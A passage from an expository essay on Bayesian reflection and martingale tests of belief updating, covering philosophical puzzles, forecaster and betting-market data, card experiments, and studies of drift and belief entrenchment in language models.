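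The crucial claim is that responding this way can be rational as well as common. Dorst and his colleagues replace reflection with a weaker requirement that Zollman and Dorst call Value. An agent values her later credences if, for any decision, she would be at least as happy to leave it to her later self as to make it now. In the coin example, she will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads and will otherwise keep her current credence of 1/2. Her later self can't choose worse than she would now, so she values her later credences even though she violates reflection. She could satisfy reflection by ignoring the news of heads and staying at 1/2, but she would be less well informed and no better off in any decision. Raising her current credence to 0.75 would not restore reflection. If she still kept her credence the same on tails, she would expect to end at 0.9375, and she would expect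 no change only if she were already certain of heads.

Zollman and Dorst also give an argument a critic could make. A bettor buys a ticket on heads from her today for $0.50. Tomorrow, if she prices the ticket at $1, he does nothing, and if she prices it at $0.50, he sells her two. She loses $0.50 either way. She could protect herself by noticing the price she is about to announce, since she would offer $0.50 only if the coin had landed tails. But then she would be certain of tails and would no longer violate reflection. Her violation therefore either exposes her to a loss or disappears once she takes the price into account.

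No set of offers guarantees her a loss if the bettor has to choose them all in advance, without responding to what she does. This result depends on her being uncertain about her own credence. Zollman and Dorst compare her with an agent who will also move to 1 or stay at 1/2 but always knows her own credence. After tails, this second agent has to give credence to "heads, and I am still unsure", which she ruled out beforehand, and a bettor can exploit her even with fixed offers.

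The violation can last only if something stops the agent from inferring her credence from her behavior. Zollman and Dorst suggest that mental noise could do this. In one model from cognitive science, a person consults her credence by drawing samples from it. If her credence is 0.6 and she draws ten samples, she will get exactly 0.6 only about a quarter of the time. So when she accepts a bet at even odds, she can't be sure that her credence is at least 0.5. The model is plausible, but it makes the betting arguments hard to state, because an agent who responds unpredictably won't reliably accept the bets that would ruin her. Zollman and Dorst leave open which notion of coherence suits such an agent.

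Certainty about one's own credences also matters in the study of disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior for an event if their posteriors are common knowledge. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, prove a version that needs neither a common prior nor evidence partitions. They still assume that anyone who assigns a probability to an event is certain that she does, which is the assumption Dorst rejects.

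The case that credences can rationally drift in a predictable way is strongest for one-off evidence that a person has never learned to interpret. But someone who has tried a hundred word puzzles has a fair idea of how often she misses a word, and if her credences still drift predictably, she is ignoring that experience.

### Thinking of a new hypothesis

An agent can also depart from the sequence of Bayesian updates when she thinks of a new hypothesis. Conditioning only redistributes her credence among hypotheses she has already considered, so she has no prior to update for the new one.

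Suppose she has seen five heads followed by five tails, has compared only hypotheses on which the coin stays the same, and now thinks of a new one: somebody may have started with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and switched halfway to one that lands tails 90% of the time. The new hypothesis gives her record a probability of 0.9^10, or 0.349, while a fair coin gives it 1/1,024, so the Bayes factor is about 357. To use it, she has to decide what credence she would have given the switch before any tosses. If she settles on 1 in 1,000, with the rest on a fair coin, her credence in the switch is now 0.26. Her latest posterior plays no part in this calculation, and she can hardly judge the prior impartially, since the data gave her the idea.

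In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, her credences in the old ones should keep their ratios. For example, an engineer might give credence 0.6 to a memory leak and 0.4 to an overloaded processor, then realize that malware could be responsible. If she gives malware 0.2, the others should fall to 0.48 and 0.32. Conditioning preserves ratios in the same way, but it removes possibilities instead of adding them. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility should get.

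Anna Mahtani has shown that the rule can contradict itself. A guest is staying in a flat that her friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. She hears singing in the shower and thinks Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Bob is the only tenant she knows of, so she also gives equal credence to "a tenant is singing" and "the landlord is singing". Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. If she gives this person 0.2 and keeps Bob and the landlord equal at 0.4 each, "a tenant is singing" rises to 0.6 and its ratio to "the landlord is singing" is no longer 1, so she can't preserve both ratios. A defender can reply that the rule covers only the most specific possibilities, but which ones count as most specific depends on how she happened to describe them before.

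Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson proposed a looser requirement in 2021, called awareness reflection (reported in London and Mohseni 2025, *Learning the Value of Value Learning*). It requires an agent's present credence to match the credence she expects to have after the growth in awareness she anticipates. If the engineer expects an hour of brainstorming to make a memory leak look less likely, on average, she should lower her credence in it now. The ratios between her credences may change, provided she doesn't expect the changes to shift her credences in a particular direction.

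London and Mohseni extend this to values by requiring that an agent's present valuation of an option equal the value the agent expects it to have after reflection. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange and see no options except dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Neither could have listed this division beforehand, but if either expected "divide the orange" to look better on reflection, that party should already have valued it more highly.

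These principles can guide an agent who knows roughly what kind of discovery to expect, such as an engineer who reserves some credence for causes she hasn't thought of. They give little guidance to someone whose new idea takes her entirely by surprise. Before the idea occurred to her, she had no list of possible later credences and no weights for them, so her prior had no average to match.

### Infinitely many outcomes

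The identity can also fail for an agent who has considered every possible piece of evidence, if the list is infinite. The proof then needs countable additivity to ensure that the probabilities of "H and E1", "H and E2" and so on add up to P(H).

Suppose an agent rejects that axiom and thinks that somebody has chosen two whole numbers, X and Y, independently, with every number equally likely each time. Any particular number then has probability zero, and so does any finite range. Before she looks at either number, her credence that Y is larger is 1/2, by symmetry. If she looks at X and sees 5,000, she will be certain that Y is larger, because only finitely many whole numbers are 5,000 or less. The same is true for any other value of X. But if she looks at Y instead, she will be certain that X is larger, so she can choose which certainty to acquire by choosing which number to look at.

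De Finetti, who rejected countable additivity as a requirement, knew about such effects and accepted them. Her credences lack the property he called conglomerability, which requires a credence in H to lie within the range of the credences conditional on each item in the partition. Here her credence in H would have to be 1 if the partition is the possible values of X, and 0 if it is the possible values of Y. Easwaran's *Expected Accuracy Supports Conditionalization-and Conglomerability and Reflection* defends conglomerability, conditionalization and reflection by appeal to accuracy.

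Free information can also harm this agent. Suppose she can buy, for $0.60, a bet that pays $1 if Y is larger. She now values the bet at $0.50 and would refuse it. If she looks at X first, she is certain to accept, and by her present credences she would lose $0.10 on average, so she would pay up to $0.10 not to look. For this reason, London and Mohseni list countable additivity among the conditions of Good's theorem on the value of information.

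Countable additivity guarantees reflection for credences, which stay between 0 and 1, but not for estimates of quantities without an upper limit. John Broome gave an example in 1995. Somebody puts 2^n dollars in one envelope and twice as much in another, where n is a whole number from 0 upward with probability (1/3) × (2/3)^n, and hands an agent one of the two at random. If she opens it and finds $1, the other must hold $2. If she finds any larger amount x, the other holds 2x with probability 2/5 and x/2 with probability 3/5, which is 1.1x on average. So she will want to swap no matter how much she finds, although she has no reason to prefer either envelope before opening hers. The expected amount in each envelope is infinite, so she has no finite present estimate that could equal the average of her later ones.

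## Tests on forecasters, markets and language models

A researcher can check whether a forecaster's beliefs change as a Bayesian's would without knowing what evidence she saw. A Bayesian's expected change in belief is zero, so the researcher collects many sequences of beliefs, weights each change by a quantity available before it, and checks whether the weighted changes average to zero.

The choice of quantity determines which faults the test can detect. Weighting every change equally tests for a general drift up or down, and weighting each change by the one before it tests for reversals. Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement with falling uncertainty tests for drift toward 1/2. They simulated sets of 100 belief sequences from agents who overweighted every signal by 20%. The movement test detected the error 62% of the time, the reversal test 14% and the general drift test 3%. For agents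 who updated correctly but started at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the general drift test detected the error 52% of the time and the movement test only 6%, about as often as it would flag a perfect Bayesian.

### What a predictable change shows

The average change in a Bayesian agent's beliefs is zero only by her own probabilities. A predictable change can therefore come from a fault in her updating, her prior or the measurement of her beliefs, and the test alone is not enough to tell which.

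Suppose many people each have a credence of 0.5 that the coin in front of them is biased, with a 0.8 chance of heads, and 0.5 that it is fair. If half the coins are biased and everyone conditions on one toss, their average credence in "biased" stays at 0.5. If only a fifth of the coins are biased, heads comes up 56% of the time instead of 65%, and the average falls to 0.47 although everyone has updated correctly. The average also falls to 0.47 if half the coins are biased but people overreact to tails, moving to 0.2 instead of 0.286. If they move to 0.286 but tell the researcher 0.2, their reports are identical to those of people who overreact.

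A forecaster can also pass these tests while ignoring evidence, because someone who never reads the polls has the same beliefs as a Bayesian without access to them.

A forecaster can pass the usual check, calibration, and still have faults that these tests detect. She is calibrated if the things she calls 75% likely happen 75% of the time. Suppose she receives a series of signals, each right 75% of the time, and bases each credence on the latest signal alone. She always reports 0.75 or 0.25 and is perfectly calibrated. But after she reports 0.75, her next report will be 0.5625 on average, so her changes are predictable. She will also keep switching between the two figures no matter how many signals she receives.

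### Noise and other sources of extra movement

Random errors in reported beliefs create reversals that don't occur in the beliefs themselves. Suppose a forecaster's credence stays at 0.5, but each time someone asks, she says 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability. After a report of 0.55, her next one will be 0.05 lower on average, and after a report of 0.45 it will be 0.05 higher. The expected squared change between reports is 0.005, although she has learned nothing. In general, random error with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected squared change at each update, with no matching fall in uncertainty.

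Augenblick and Rabin measured the effect of noise and rounding in reported beliefs by simulating an agent who receives 20 signals, each right 75% of the time, and then learns the truth. They divided the average movement in her beliefs by the average fall in uncertainty, which gives a ratio of 1 for a Bayesian. With enough noise that 95% of her reports fell in a range 0.1 wide when her credence was 1/2, the ratio rose only to 1.022. A range of 0.2 raised it to 1.084. Rounding to the nearest 5% hardly changed the ratio, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.094, but the effect of rounding varied erratically with the strength of the signals.

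They also simulated two kinds of faulty updating. In one, the agent raises every Bayes factor to a fixed power, like the agents in Cripps's examples who count their evidence twice or at half weight. In the other, she raises her prior odds to a power before each update. If that power is below 1, she gives too little weight to what she already knew, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

| Power | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
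|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio when applied to each Bayes factor | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Ratio when applied to the prior odds | 2.44 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Neglecting the prior has a large effect because the neglect compounds. If an agent raises her prior to the power 0.75 at each update, a signal from ten updates ago keeps only 0.75^10, or about 6%, of its original weight, so her credence never settles. A ratio of 1.2 could therefore come from counting new evidence about 20% too heavily, from slightly neglecting the prior, or from very noisy reports.

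### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin analyzed almost 600,000 forecasts from a study that ran from 2011 to 2014 and found that credences moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. The study's organizers recruited more than 3,400 volunteers through scientific societies, research centers and alumni associations. They paid the volunteers for taking part rather than for accuracy, and encouraged them to keep revising their probabilities for 291 geopolitical events.

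Reporting noise is unlikely to explain all of the excess movement. To do so, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 at a credence of 1/2, so that people who meant 50% would say less than 35% or more than 65% about a quarter of the time. Excess movement was also a lasting trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with that in the second half.

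A lasting trait isn't necessarily a fault in updating, though. Some people may always report carelessly, and others may start out too confident. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.9 to events that happen 70% of the time, and doesn't forecast again until she learns the outcome. Her average movement is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which exceeds her starting uncertainty of 0.09. The study shows that the forecasters as a group were not well-calibrated Bayesians, but it doesn't show how much of the 20% came from their first forecasts.

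An algorithm's probabilities don't contain such noise, but they can still violate the martingale property. The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, based on how often teams in similar situations won over about the previous ten years. In 11,753 games from 2006 to 2010, these probabilities moved 7% less than uncertainty fell. With more than 900,000 estimates, that gap is too large to be chance. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the game may have changed. If late leads had become safer than they were in the older games, the algorithm would underestimate the leading team's chance of winning, and its estimates for that team would tend to keep rising.

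They also point out that an algorithm can forget earlier information. Suppose teams that lead 2–0 always win, while teams that lead 2–1 win 75% of the time. An algorithm that uses only the current score will drop from 1 to 0.75 when the trailing team scores, although the 2–0 lead had already ruled out a loss. Its forecasts would still be calibrated. Forgetting would normally add movement, so a change in the game fits the shortfall better.

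Their third test used Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against each other. If a contract that pays $1 when a team wins costs $0.60, the test treats the market's probability of a win as 0.6. For games from 2006 to 2014, counting only the first trade in each minute, the ratio was 1.046. Tiny trades at odd prices act like reporting noise, and excluding trades below 1% of the average size lowered the ratio to 1.012. The ratio was 1.16 for American football and between 0.99 and 1.04 for soccer, baseball, basketball and hockey. Overall, the market came much closer to the Bayesian standard than the volunteers did. But a price isn't any one person's belief, so the test also assumes that prices can stand in for probabilities.

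### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Errors that cancel can leave a ratio close to 1. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) began with an experiment on 500 people. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability. In the simplest version, one deck had a share p of diamonds and the other 1 − p. Participants saw one card and gave their probability for each deck. Under Bayes' rule, the card should move their credence in a deck from 1/2 to either p or 1 − p.

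People moved too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence. Measuring the strength of a card by the logarithm of its Bayes factor, the researchers found that people acted as if it were

0.88 × (true strength)^0.76.

By this formula, a card that should take someone to 0.51 takes her to about 0.52, twice as far from 0.5, while a card that should take her to 0.9 takes her only to 0.83. Overreaction gives way to underreaction at about 0.64. Earlier experiments led many researchers to think that people mostly underreact, but none of the 21 papers in a survey of this kind of task used a signal weaker than 0.6.

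Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by imprecise perception. People have a rough sense of how strong evidence usually is, and they tend to judge each card as closer to that strength than it really is. In support, they report that both errors were smaller among participants who did better on a short reasoning test, and shrank with experience. Distrust of the stated odds, which Noor and Yang proposed as a cause of underreaction, can't explain the whole pattern, because people who suspected that the card might tell them nothing would underreact to weak cards as well.

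The errors also affected what people would pay for information. Most participants bought at least one of the cards offered for sale when p was 0.55 or lower, although the best choice was to buy none. When p was 0.73, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% bought fewer.

To look for the same pattern in markets, where they couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, the researchers used the time left until the outcome as a substitute. One play is usually weak evidence about the winner early in a game and much stronger evidence near the end. They divided games into 24 periods and compared average movement with the average fall in uncertainty in each. For a Bayesian, the two are equal in every period, so a graph of one against the other is a line through the origin with a slope of 1.

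In all five sports on Betfair, the line started above zero and had a slope below 1, so prices moved too much early in games and too little late in games. Basketball had the lowest slope, 0.81, although its overall ratio of 0.99 was almost exactly 1. Probabilities inferred from the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, also moved too much at first and too little later, with the change coming about ten trading days before expiry. The slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after an adjustment for investors who pay extra for protection against a fall.

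An agent who followed the formula from the card experiment would not be a divisible updater. Suppose she starts with a credence of 1/2 and receives ten independent signals, each of which should raise a credence of 1/2 to 0.55. Conditioning on all ten would take her to 0.88. The formula would take her to 0.93 if she applied it to each signal in turn, but only to 0.82 if she applied it once to all ten as a single piece of evidence.

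### Four signals in turn

That calculation assumes she treats each signal the same way wherever it falls in a sequence. Sarnoff tested this assumption. Her participants tried to guess which of two equally likely states was true. They saw four signals, each right with probability 0.6 in one version and 0.8 in another, and gave a new credence after each. In a separate task, the same people were told priors at every multiple of 5% and, for each one, said what they would believe after a single signal.

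The experimenter could match each step in a sequence with the same participant's answer to the same problem in isolation. Suppose a participant reached 70% after two signals and then saw a third in the same direction. Her next credence should equal the one she gave when the experimenter told her that the prior was 70% and showed her that signal. This should hold for any updating rule, Bayesian or not, that uses only the latest credence and the new signal.

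Participants' credences moved in the right direction and were close to the Bayesian answer on average, but between a quarter and a third of participants showed order effects. The relevant sequences had three signals favoring one state and one favoring the other. In this group, credence in the state with three signals was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the opposing signal came last than when it came earlier, and these participants often favored the other state. The effect nearly disappeared if another signal followed.

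The other participants were nearly free of order effects, but they still broke the rule that the latest posterior should summarize the past. In a sequence, they reacted more to signals that agreed with the earlier ones, and less to signals that conflicted, than they did from the same prior in isolation. This made their credences up to 15 points more extreme in the sequence, about as much as another signal would have added. The group with order effects also broke the rule. When the conflicting signal came last, their final credence was 12 points lower in the sequence than in the matched problem. These are differences between averages, so they don't show that every participant broke the rule.

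One possible explanation is that people ignore a prior given as a bare number. To check this, Sarnoff gave some people a prior of 0.6 and three signals. Others started at even odds and got four signals, the first of which took them to exactly 0.6. The second group still ended up with more extreme credences. She suggests that people judge all the signals together. Two signals one way and one the other way should leave someone exactly where a single signal would, but credences were 4 to 10 points higher when participants reached equivalent evidence after more signals.

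Two people who both have a credence of 70% may react differently to the same news because they got there by different routes. This limits what researchers can learn from experiments with one update, which make up most of the literature. It also makes martingale tests harder to interpret, because a test that uses only the current credence will average the two people's errors together.

### Language models that continue a sequence

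A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it processes a prompt, but its predictions depend on what the prompt contains. If the prompt lists the results of 50 coin tosses, the model's probability of heads on the next toss depends on those results much as a Bayesian's would. Several researchers have argued that this effect, called "in-context learning", approximates Bayesian inference.

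Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, were the first to use martingales to test whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Their test relies on the fact that someone who treats coin tosses as interchangeable must give the next toss and any later one the same probability of heads. For example, someone with a beta(6,1) distribution for a coin's chance of heads gives the next toss a probability of 6/7. Her probability for the toss after it is 6/7 × 7/8 + 1/7 × 6/8, which is also 6/7.

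They showed each model a set of tosses, let it generate more, repeated this many times, and compared the early generated tosses with the later ones. They ran a Bayesian program with a uniform prior through the same procedure to see how much the early and late tosses would differ by chance. The models were the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

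After 50 tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were much more common when the models generated 100 more. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease. The largest version of GPT-3 did better than these two later models, and Falck and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may have made them less coherent.

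They illustrate the danger with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company uses a language model to fill in the other 50, a model that drifts will change its prediction on average just from the results it generated.

The conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian needs qualifying. A Bayesian who thought the coin was wearing down could reasonably give the 75th toss a different probability from the 51st. The model's probability for any one future toss is a martingale by construction, under its own predictions for the tosses in between. Tosses of one coin should be treated as interchangeable, and the test shows that the models don't treat them that way. Small errors can also add up over long runs of generated text, so the researchers relied mainly on short runs.

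Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, cites these results as a warning to social scientists who use language models in place of survey respondents. She argues that a model has no posterior because its weights don't change when it reads new evidence. But a fixed rule can still make Bayesian predictions. The formula (n1 + 1)/(n + 2) for the probability of heads after n1 heads in n tosses never changes, and it gives exactly the predictions of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Madden's practical advice is still sound. She recommends that researchers draw each simulated person independently and not let the model read its earlier answers, which removes the opportunity for drift.

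### Repeated answers to one question

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on common-sense multiple-choice questions, which are closer than coin tosses to what most people ask these models. The model answered the same question many times in a row. Each question had only a few possible answers, so the researchers could read the model's exact probability for each answer before every reply.

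With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift nearly vanished when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Training the model further with a penalty for drift also reduced it, without making the answers less accurate.

A stable average does not prove that the beliefs are a martingale, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half the runs have a probability of 0.8 for answer A, the other half have 0.2, and the two halves swap probabilities at every step. The average stays at 0.5, but every change is predictable. A model can also satisfy the martingale property without updating sensibly. If it gives A a probability of 0.7 at first and then keeps repeating the first answer it samples, its probability for A will go to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 otherwise,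 which averages 0.7.

A model's own earlier answers are also not evidence about the question. A person who knew she had drawn such answers at random from her own credences would not change those credences. This design measures the probability of the next item in a list of answers, which reflects the model's predictions about such lists as well as about the question.

### Beliefs inferred from written reasoning

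Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the starting point of this reasoning predicts where it will go. They ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 on three kinds of task. The models forecast events from prediction sites, judged opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and used reviews to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept papers.

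Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and scored on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly it supported a proposition. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant.

M, the Martingale Score, should be zero. A score of 0.1 means that a belief that starts at 0.9 will rise by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3. He and colleagues tested each model on each task with three prompts, and the score was positive in 51 of the 54 settings, a pattern they call belief entrenchment. The average score per step of reasoning was 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on opinions.

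Random scoring errors can't account for the positive M, because an accidentally high first score tends to be followed by a lower one, which would push M below zero. But hesitant first statements could produce a positive M without any stubbornness. If a model first says 0.6 about propositions that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 about those that are true 20% of the time, sound reasoning would, on average, raise the 0.6 beliefs and lower the 0.4 ones.

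The accuracy results count against this innocent reading, at least for forecasts. Settings with scores further from zero tended to have less accurate forecasts. Those with scores near zero did slightly better than always forecasting 50%, and those near 0.04 did worse. The researchers found no such link for the conference papers, and they attribute this to inconsistency in the conference's own decisions.

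Other results fit the label less well. In the three exceptions, the prompt told the model to keep its initial view of a paper, yet beliefs tended to move the other way. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. The score also misses one kind of fault because of the fitted constant, since a model that raised every belief by 0.1 would get a perfect score of zero.

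The study also departs from the textbook case in that the models gathered no new evidence while they reasoned, so an ideal Bayesian would not have changed her credences. Applying the martingale property here means treating each step of reasoning as an observation. That is reasonable for a thinker with limited powers, who learns something by working through an argument and should not be able to predict which way it will move her credences. However, "belief" here means the confidence a reader would find in the text, and the researchers make no claim about what the model internally represents.

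### Newer models and the wording of the question

The newest models that He and colleagues tested came out in the first half of 2025. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, several with training data from after December 2025, but they tested coherence at one time rather than over a series of updates. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events the next day. Treating the answers as prices, they calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee.

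In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two mutually exclusive events, and 0.8167 to one or the other happening. A bettor could buy the first two bets and sell the third for a sure gain of 3.3 cents on $3 of stakes, or about 1 cent per dollar. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

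Irrelevant details in the prompt made the guaranteed profit up to ten times larger, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that a model's stated probabilities may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. This matters for martingale tests because, if stated probabilities shift with wording, a researcher who asks a model for its credence before and after some news could record a change that has nothing to do with the news. Repeating the question in fresh sessions without any news would show how much of the change comes from the questioning itself.
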